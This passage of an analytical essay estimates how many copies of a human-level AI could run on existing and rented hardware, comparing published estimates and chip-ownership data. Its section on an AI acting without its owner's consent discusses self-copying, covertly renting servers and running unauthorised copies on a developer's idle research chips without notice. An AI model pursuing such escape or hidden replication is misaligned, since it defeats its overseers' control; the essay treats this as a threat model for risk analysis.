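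This resembles the early and gradual arrival that Sandberg thought safer, although it would be gradual only by comparison. Within, at most, those three years, the same hardware could run 100 times as many workers at the original level. If capacity doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, a hundredfold increase would take more than 13 years.

A developer can also reduce the compute a task needs by having one model find good answers through long reasoning, then training another to reach them with less. DeepSeek did something like this during V3's post-training, when it distilled reasoning ability from an R1 model while controlling the length of V3's answers. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of inference scaling depend crucially on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train models. Serving customers this way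 requires a lot of compute for every task, whereas in training the developer does the long reasoning once and may get a model whose copies all need little compute per task.

New chips also make it possible to run more copies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An estimate of the number of copies based on FLOP/s alone would have missed much of that growth.

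When inference gets cheaper, owners of a human-level AI may keep spending heavily on each task to get better answers instead of running more copies. There could then be few copies working at the best level available at any time, while the number that could work at the previous year's best level grew quickly. The second number matters more for the danger of a sudden large workforce, because a human-level AI doesn't become less useful when a better one exists.

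The number of copies that can run on the first day may also be far below the number a month later, even with the same weights and chips. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, starting on the day of its release. Its serving performance reportedly improved a hundredfold in 26 days. A developer can do much of the engineering needed for such gains before releasing its own model, but someone who had just stolen the weights of an unfamiliar model might have to start with the slow version.

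## Estimates of the number of copies

Published estimates of how many copies could run range from thousands to billions. Each divides an amount of hardware by what one mind needs. The estimates are based on very different hardware, and some measure a mind by the processing power of a brain while others use the text it has to produce.

### Estimates from the brain

In 2012 nobody had a human-level program to measure, so Sotala collected guesses about the computing power one mind would need. For an AI built from scratch, the figures ran from 10¹¹ FLOP/s (Moravec) to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Bostrom), and one author thought an ordinary computer of the time would be enough. For an upload running at the speed of a living brain, Sandberg and Bostrom thought 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s most likely. An AI built from scratch could need far less than an upload because its designers can use any method that works, while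 an upload has to reproduce every detail of the brain that matters.

The range of 14 orders of magnitude, from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s per mind, is too wide to support any estimate of the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run its models in 2025. That is enough for a billion minds that need 10¹¹ FLOP/s each, a million that need 10¹⁴, or a hundred that need 10¹⁸. If a mind needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI would have needed 100,000 times as much hardware to run one.

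The lowest figure seems to result partly from a conversion between units. Some researchers had measured computing power in instructions per second, and Sotala converted their figures to FLOP/s with a rough rule in which FLOP/s grow only as the 0.8th power of instructions per second. The rule converts Moravec's estimate of about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to little more than 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Sotala warns that no reliable conversion exists.

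For the estimate of 12,000 copies, Sotala assumed that a mind needs 10¹³ FLOP/s and that an AI spreads by hacking, as the builders of botnets do. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge, and the largest in the research that Sotala cites had 350,000 members. The speed of a typical home computer comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their machines to science. Its 290,000 active computers reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s together, or 3.4 × 10⁹ each. Sotala supposed that future computers would be a hundred times faster. The sum is then

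(10¹⁵ / 290,000) × 100 × 350,000 / 10¹³ = 12,069

Each copy would occupy 29 computers.

The estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s for one mind has held up surprisingly well. A session of Kimi K3 that writes 20 tokens a second uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so 10¹³ would run two or three of them. The hundredfold increase in speed, which gave Sotala 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per computer, was too low for any computer with a good gaming card, since many of those cards are more than ten times faster than that. The 350,000 computers are at the top of a wide range. Sotala also mentions a finding that the effective size of a botnet rarely exceeds a few thousand computers, and 3,000 would run only about 100 copies.

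Sotala's unstated assumption that any 29 computers can pool their arithmetic and run one mind is the input that fails for a current large model. K3's weights would take up 54 gigabytes on each of the 29, and most home computers don't have enough fast memory to hold them. Connections between home computers are also slow, so the chain of 61 in the earlier calculation could run DeepSeek-V3 at only about half a token a second per session.

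This doesn't make 12,000 too high. If all 350,000 machines had 16-gigabyte graphics cards and never went offline, they would form about 5,700 such chains, with room for some three million sessions. Together these would write about 1.6 million tokens a second, not far below the output of DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025. But each session would need more than two days to finish a task that takes 100,000 tokens. In practice the hacker could run far fewer sessions, because most hacked computers have no such card.

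### Estimates from the training cluster

Other authors took the hardware that trains an AI and worked out how many copies it could run afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead the funder Open Philanthropy, did this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by weight of numbers. The inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the brain and other biological comparisons to estimate what it would take to train a transformative AI. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running one copy:

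10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Strictly, the result is an amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. A cluster that took a year to train the model could run 317 million copies at once. A cluster that did the same training in 100 days would have to be larger and could run about 1.2 billion.

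Both inputs are speculative. The 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for running such an AI, and the 10³⁰ FLOP is ten times what Cotra expected to be available for training in 2036. Using Cotra's figures for both would cut the result a hundredfold, to about three million copy-years, if a training run that small were enough to produce the AI. Karnofsky argues that the estimate is more likely to be too low, because if AI takes longer to arrive, the likely reason is that training needs more compute, which would leave more hardware for copies.

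The training run in this example is also far beyond current computing capacity. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) writes that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If GPT-4 took 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that site would need between 120 and 180 years to reach 10³⁰ FLOP. Lee expected a larger site, Colossus 2, to have more than twice Fairwater's capacity by the end of 2026, but the run would still take at least several decades there.

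Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, started from a model that existed. In 2023 Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. The steps are short:

1. Training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the cluster delivered 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
2. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, that much compute implies about 500 billion parameters, so each token costs 10¹² FLOP.
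3. The cluster can therefore write three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

Davidson's arithmetic is right, and the formula from the previous section, N = 3D / (T × s), gives the same answer for 10 trillion training tokens. The inputs are less certain. With 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and the same model size, the estimate is 200,000 copies. Lee says GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, which would raise Davidson's figure to between 350,000 and 390,000. In an interview, Davidson also gave the speed as ten words a second rather than ten tokens. Ten words is about 13 tokens, and at that speed the cluster could run only 225,000 copies.

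Correcting the assumption that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it changes the estimate more. DeepSeek's whole service achieved a little under a quarter of the throughput that this assumption implies. The same fraction would reduce the estimate for GPT-4 to about 70,000 copies. None of these corrections changes the estimate by a factor of ten or more, which is unusual in this literature.

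Davidson then extrapolated that their training clusters could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. This assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. It would then take a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so its training cluster could run ten times as many copies. GPT-5 would have had 5 trillion parameters on this assumption, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. OpenAI seems to have reduced the compute needed to run its models instead of making them larger, so the extrapolation is a poor guide to how much compute a copy of GPT-5 needs.

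Dario Amodei wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it". Amodei adds that this number matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027, and that each instance could work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei bases the speed estimate on how long models and people take to read or write a page, but gives no calculation for the number of instances.

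A rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures suggests that a very large cluster could run a million instances of a model as small as Kimi K2.6 at ten times human speed. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, a million instances working ten times as fast would write 84 million tokens a second. According to Epoch AI, the 48,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write 6 billion tokens a second with K2.6, if each request had 25,000 tokens of input. The million instances would then need about 670 racks. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is common in long programming sessions, they would need about 8,000 racks, or a sixth of the total. The real number of racks would be higher, because Epoch AI assumed sessions of only 35 tokens a second and faster sessions use the chips less efficiently. At a hundred times human speed,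 each instance would have to write 840 tokens a second, which is much harder.

An instance that works ten times as fast as a person does ten people's work, so it matters whether an estimate counts instances or workers. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a model in 2030 would work five times as fast as a person, and that its training compute would be enough for 1.8 million years of human-speed work. The copies could do all of this work in 2.4 months, which implies 1.8 million copies doing the work of nine million people. If training takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the figure mentioned in the post, each person's worth of work needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to Karnofsky's assumption.

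### Counting digital workers by their tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run on the hardware it had at the time. One digital worker equals one person's work on the tasks that AIs can already do. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the number of tokens that match a day of human work, so the estimate doesn't depend on figures for the brain or a training run.

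Epoch AI estimated the daily tokens in two ways, the first of which starts from hardware. Using press reports, it put OpenAI's total at 1.1 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick), with a range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44 per cent of these, or 480,000, were running models. Epoch AI assumed that chips running a model achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, which gave about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the estimate is 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

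The second method starts from the number of messages users send. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year before, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that connects directly to OpenAI's models might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

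It is harder to estimate how many tokens make up a day of human work. Counting only what people write or say would miss most of their thinking, so Epoch AI used the speed of thought. At 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. But this assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The alternative estimate was based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses to finish real tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a collection of mostly software tasks and knows how long each takes a skilled person. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

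Epoch AI combined the two measures because the exchange rate between tokens and human thinking time varies widely by task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than the equivalent of a person's thinking time. The median estimate was about 7 million digital workers, compared with 2.1 million employees at the world's largest employer, and the 90 per cent interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

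Seven million digital workers could not have taken over seven million jobs, because nearly every job includes tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of compute. GPT-5 was cheap to use for the tasks it could do. An hour of debugging by a programmer might cost $50 to $100, and the same work by GPT-5 about $1 to $10.

OpenAI could not have assigned all these workers to something new, because they represent the hardware that was already answering ChatGPT's users. But the estimate leaves out the 56 per cent of OpenAI's chips that were training models or running experiments. If OpenAI had used those to run GPT-5 as well, the median would have been about 16 million.

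A digital worker is a measure of output, but in this case the number of digital workers is close to the number of sessions that could run at once. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for about 6 million sessions at 35 tokens a second. The match is partly a coincidence, because if GPT-5 needed ten times as many tokens for an hour's work, there would still be about 6 million sessions, but they would do a tenth as much work.

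### The brain method on the same hardware

Epoch AI also applied the older method to OpenAI's chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 116,000 minds, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI calls this about 500 times fewer than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000, or about 60 times 116,000.

Even a factor of 60 overstates the disagreement, because the two methods assume different working hours. The token method counts workers equivalent to a person who works eight hours a day, while the brain method assumes that each mind runs around the clock. At that rate, 116,000 minds would do as much work as about 350,000 people on eight-hour days, so the token method gives about 20 times as many workers as the brain method.

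The token method implies a computing power of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per mind (10²⁵ FLOP spread over seven million workers and an eight-hour day). That is a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for the brain, half of Karnofsky's and five times Sotala's. Nobody knows the brain's processing power to within a factor of 20, so the two methods agree about as well as could be expected. Both could still be wrong about a human-level AI, which might need far more tokens than GPT-5 or have far more parameters.

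### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has recently grown around fourfold a year. If everything else stayed the same, the 7 million digital workers of October 2025 would have become 28 million by October 2026.

Counting FLOP/s probably understates the increase, because a new chip can outperform an old one by much more than the difference in their FLOP/s (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with an index of how fast each type of chip runs models. It finds that the world's capacity to run agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of arithmetic capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.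 If that was also true of OpenAI's chips, the estimate of 28 million would rise to 50 million.

Growth of 4.6-fold a year means a doubling every five and a half months. The third section assumed that hardware doubles every two years, so an owner had to wait 20 years for room to run 1,024 copies. At this faster rate, the wait would be four and a half years. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because Moore's law describes what a fixed budget buys, whereas much of the recent growth comes from companies spending more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has quadrupled each year and reached nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending can't grow that fast for decades. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Juniewicz and You note in *New global AI computing capacity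 is doubling every 9 months* that it grew faster in 2023.

The most direct estimate for the next few years covers all new hardware worldwide. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of fast memory from 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this memory limits accelerator production. They calculated how many accelerators equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could make, and concluded that two years' production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. Li and Bye expect the agents could easily work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States, though slow construction of data centres could delay this.

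Epoch AI's earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6 offers a check, if not an independent one, since both come from the same group. The length of the input matters a great deal:

| Input for each request | Output of all GB200 and GB300 racks, end of 2025 | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | 170 million |
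| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second | 14 million |

With the same model on the same chips, longer inputs reduce the number of sessions fortyfold. An AI that takes over somebody's job would presumably need long inputs, so the lower rows are more relevant. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as typical for a programming agent's requests.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 170 million sessions would become about 2 billion in two years, which is close to the upper bound for cheap models such as K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per token as K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, while Moonshot AI sells K2.6 at about cost, so GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run. The same chips would then support between 40 million sessions with the longest inputs and 500 million with medium ones, which is again in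 the tens to hundreds of millions.

These estimates rely on models of how chips behave. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now measures how many agents a system can run at once. Its AA-AgentPerf test replays the recorded work of real programming agents and increases the number running simultaneously until they become too slow for users to accept. It reports the result in agents per megawatt. Anyone who knows a data centre's power supply could multiply it by this figure to calculate how many of today's agents the data centre could run, without estimating FLOP/s.

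### Which input matters most

The table puts the main estimates in the same terms where the sources include enough detail. Computing power per mind is averaged over 24 hours, so Epoch AI's token method appears as 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of the 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for an eight-hour day.

| Estimate and method | Hardware | Total FLOP/s | FLOP/s for one mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala, from the brain and earlier guesses | 350,000 hacked home computers | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ | 12,000 copies |
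| Davidson, from the training cluster | GPT-4's cluster | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ | 300,000 copies |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 100,000 minds |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | the same chips | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Steinhardt, from the training cluster | a cluster of 2030 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 million copies, or 9 million workers |
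| Karnofsky, from the training cluster | a cluster of about 2036 | 3.2 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million copies for a year |
| Amodei, from the training cluster | a cluster of about 2027 | not given | not given | millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Li and Bye, from memory-chip shipments | the world's new AI chips, 2025 to 2027 | not given | not given | tens to hundreds of millions of agents, or billions of cheap ones |

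Most of the spread between these estimates comes from the hardware, because the authors had different owners and years in mind. Karnofsky's cluster has about 260,000 times the computing power of Sotala's botnet, while the estimates of the computing power needed to run one mind differ by a factor of 100 at most. The authors therefore disagree less about what a mind needs than their results suggest.

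For a given owner and date, the uncertainty is mostly about how much computation the AI needs. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total hardware is less than twice the bottom. Its estimates of the tokens in a day of human work run from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33, and those are for tasks that GPT-5 could already do. The range must be wider for a human-level AI that nobody has built. Measuring how many tokens successive models need for the same hour of work might narrow it, but counting chips more carefully won't.

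## Who can use the hardware, and how soon

Most of those estimates treat every chip as available to run copies. Premise 4 is that the AI or its owner can get access to the hardware at once. In 2026 most AI chips are already in use, and a few large companies own most of them. How many copies could start in the first days or months therefore depends on who wants to run them. That could be a developer using chips it already controls, a developer trying to rent more, or an AI acting without its owner's consent.

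### Chips the developer already controls

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 to do research and to train and run models. The last column below assumes that the chips working worldwide were equivalent to 16 million H100s, which is Epoch AI's figure if chips are installed three months after they are sold.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent interval | Share of the world's working AI chips |
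|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10 per cent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7 per cent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6 per cent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 per cent |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If spending is a fair guide to chip time, Anthropic could have run five times as many sessions by stopping all research. The increase might be smaller, because other sources give a lower total for computing. Epoch AI cites a report of about $3 billion for the first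 quarter, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second. With a half-year total of about $8.6 billion, instead of the $12.1 billion from the first two figures, the increase would be 3.6-fold.

A developer that did this would also stop work on its next model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this objection to forecasts in which millions of copies of an AI researcher run on the cluster that trained it. The copies are supposed to produce a better AI, but they would leave no hardware to train it on. The essay's very rough guess is that developers use 60 per cent of their computing power for customers, 30 per cent for training the next model and 10 per cent for experiments.

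The essay goes further and argues that AI research is short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the team progress about five times faster. On this view, if the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the developer should run no copies and use the chips for experiments instead.

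Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. One likely reason for this growth is that running copies takes little hardware compared with experiments. One per cent of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 11,900 H100s. That is enough to run about 600,000 sessions of a model like DeepSeek-V3 at the efficiency of DeepSeek's own service, or about 26,000 at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for fast sessions that read a lot of new text. Even if each copy of a human-level AI needed ten times as much hardware as one of those fast sessions, the same chips could run about 2,600 copies.

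Taking chips away from customers is expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 16.3 billion dollars, nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. It also needs the income to pay for hardware it has already ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that 70.7 billion dollars falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, about one and a half times the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic must pay much of the total whether or not it uses the hardware, as Kahn notes. But its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

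A customer who pays to use the new AI is running copies of it too. The developer could replace its old model with the new one and keep all its customers. As many copies would run as if it had kept the chips for itself, but they would be working for thousands of customers.

Google and Meta have a further source of hardware because they own more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, two and a half times as many as DeepMind was using. But roughly half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells access to Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks improvements in such systems could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta, so the company would want a good return before switching those chips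 to other work.

### Renting more

People who estimate the number of copies disagree about how far a developer could expand beyond its own hardware. On one view, the developer would be limited to its own cluster for some time, because rival companies want the same chips and a government that built the AI would probably keep it on secure machines. If two or three developers reached human level at the same time, each would have its own population of copies.

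The opposing view is that a company whose AI could do any remote job could turn computing power directly into income. It would outbid the cloud companies' other customers and spend what it earned on more chips, until its copies were running on most of the world's AI hardware. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level AIs whichever company won. If somebody leaked the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run them.

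Defenders of the first view reply that this takes time, because customers have to decide to buy the AI's services and cloud companies have promised much of their hardware to others under long contracts. Opponents of that view accept that there would be a delay, but doubt that anything the developer did during it would change what happened afterwards.

For a leading developer, the disagreement is over a factor of about ten. At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in operation together had about nine times the computing power OpenAI was using. The factor is about 46 if the starting point is a training cluster with a fifth of OpenAI's chips.

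A developer that wanted the rest of the hardware would have to deal with only a few owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All but Meta are major cloud companies, so a handful of contracts could in principle cover a large part of the world's supply.

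These owners are also competitors. Anthropic warns in its filing for investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the way it uses their machines, as Forlini reports. A cloud company that saw how much a human-level AI was earning would have a strong reason to raise its prices or keep the chips for its own AI. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so they would gain from its growth.

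Chips were already scarce in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent that year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. A company with a human-level AI could afford a much larger increase in chip prices. If an hour of programming sells for 50 dollars and the AI needs 10 dollars' worth of computing to do it, the company can pay five times the current price for chips and still break even. At first it could outbid almost anyone, but as it sold more of this labour, the price of the labour would fall and so would the amount the company could bid.

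A deal from May 2026 shows how quickly hardware can change hands. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Both belong to SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), capacity would build up during May and June. A developer could therefore gain the use of a competitor's entire data centre in about two months and add at least a quarter to the hardware it had at the end of 2025.

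Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if it found a more profitable use for them, such as running a human-level AI of its own.

Anthropic's accounts are a broader test of the outbidding argument, because its sales grew about as fast as anyone could expect without a human-level AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing took two quarters to more than triple, rising from about 3 billion dollars in the first quarter to nearly 10 billion in the third, and part of the increase went on higher prices. So a company with fast-growing revenue got much more hardware within six months, but nowhere near most of the world's supply.

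Once a developer has rented all the computing power that others will give up, it has to wait for new chips. These arrive quickly by the standards of most industries. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. Sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter was rising about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

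Data centres take longer to build, about two years for one that draws a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers therefore order well ahead, and some of Anthropic's contracts start only between 2028 and 2031.

More money would help less than one might expect, because sites with a large power connection, permits and equipment are harder to find than lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of loans for a project that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the loans pays for more than a gigawatt of chips, but the lenders release this money in some 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack is using five sites, under several developers, so that work can proceed on all of them at once.

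These figures give rough values for u, the share of suitable hardware that the owner can use, in the formula N = Hku/h. If the suitable hardware is all the AI chips in operation, u for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was about 0.05, counting the chips that were serving customers, and would have been about 0.11 if it had stopped all research. Renting a data centre the size of Colossus 1 from another company would have added 0.02 after a month or two. To reach 0.5, OpenAI would have needed several million chips that other companies were using.

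Without a human-level AI, the leading developers would take years to outbid others for most of the world's AI computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's total between them and quadruple their computing power every year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. A human-level AI would shorten this by earning its developer more money to bid with. But for the first month or two, the developer's own chips are a good guide to the number of copies it could run, and outbidding matters mainly in the months after that.

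If the weights leaked, the AI could spread to more hardware faster than it could through contracts. Cloud companies might refuse to run a stolen model, but other chip owners could run it as soon as they stopped running something else. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100 equivalents, nearly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes a "significant minority" of chips to other owners outside the largest companies. Even without a leak, others might soon have a similar AI, because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones on standard tests. If the gap were the same at human level, anyone with enough chips could run a similar AI about three months after the developer.

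### An AI acting without its owner's consent

Sotala's 12,000 copies ran on hacked home computers. These are idle for much of the day, and their owners may not notice an extra program. But home computers run large models very slowly, so an AI that wanted many useful copies would need accelerators in data centres. The companies that own these accelerators charge for them by the hour and have good reason to check what is running on them. While chips are scarce, anyone who steals time on one is probably delaying a paying customer's job.

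An AI wouldn't have to be near the hardware to use it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 survey, notes that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many systems are available through the cloud.

 It would need only an account and the money to pay for it.

Renting enough chips for a large population of copies would be expensive. At the 2 dollars an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each accelerator, 1 per cent of the world's working AI chips, or 160,000 H100s, would cost 7.7 million dollars a day, or 2.8 billion a year. They would use about as much electricity as 140,000 American homes. The world's supply of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and if that rate continued, the AI would have to triple its holdings every year to keep its 1 per cent. A new customer placing orders this large would attract attention even if its payments were valid.

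Small numbers of copies are much easier to hide and pay for. A server with eight accelerators costs 16 dollars an hour at the same price, or less than 400 dollars a day. With eight H200s, it could run about 17 fast sessions of a model like DeepSeek's R1, so each would have to earn just under a dollar an hour to cover its costs. An AI that could do paid work over the internet might earn that much, and could then rent a second server.

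Open-weight models make this easier. Anyone may download them, so a company that rents out servers has no reason to be suspicious when it finds a copy on its machines. A closed model would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's network. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench found that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves, but did not yet pose a credible threat of completing the whole process unaided.

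A closed model could run extra copies on its developer's own chips, where its weights already are, without stealing the weights or paying for hardware. A thousandth of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have run nearly 4,000 fast sessions of a model like R1. Research chips are sometimes idle between experiments, so a load of that size might go unnoticed for a while, but a much larger one would delay someone's training run.

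Whether a few thousand unauthorised copies could grow into a large population depends on how much better they are than everyone else at earning, stealing or inventing. Hanson doubted that any small group could be good enough. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage in which he compares the scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot". A small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Within days or months, they become better at theft or innovation than the rest of the world put together and take over, even though the rest of the world also uses AIs to innovate and to protect itself from theft.

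Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubt. Several concern research. He argues, for example, that most progress doesn't come from a few geniuses and that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware. If algorithms do depend on hardware in this way, a group with little hardware should fall further behind, not catch up. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites often support these claims less strongly than the confident wording suggests.

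In a comment on the same page, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall predicted a less dramatic course, in which AI would start to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. This is close to what happened, so an AI that escaped onto a few rented servers would now face companies with millions of chips and capable AIs of their own. Hanson's doubt applies much less to those companies, because a developer that already has a tenth of the world's AI computing power doesn't start with tiny resources and can run its copies openly.

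## Whether more copies mean more power

Premise 5 is that more copies mean more power. A developer with a tenth of the world's AI computing power could run a very large workforce, but it isn't obvious how much more a million copies could achieve than a thousand. Human organisations don't become twice as powerful when they double in size, because their members have their own interests, misunderstand one another and wait for one another's results. The early writers expected copies of a digital mind to avoid many of these problems.

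### Copies that share a goal

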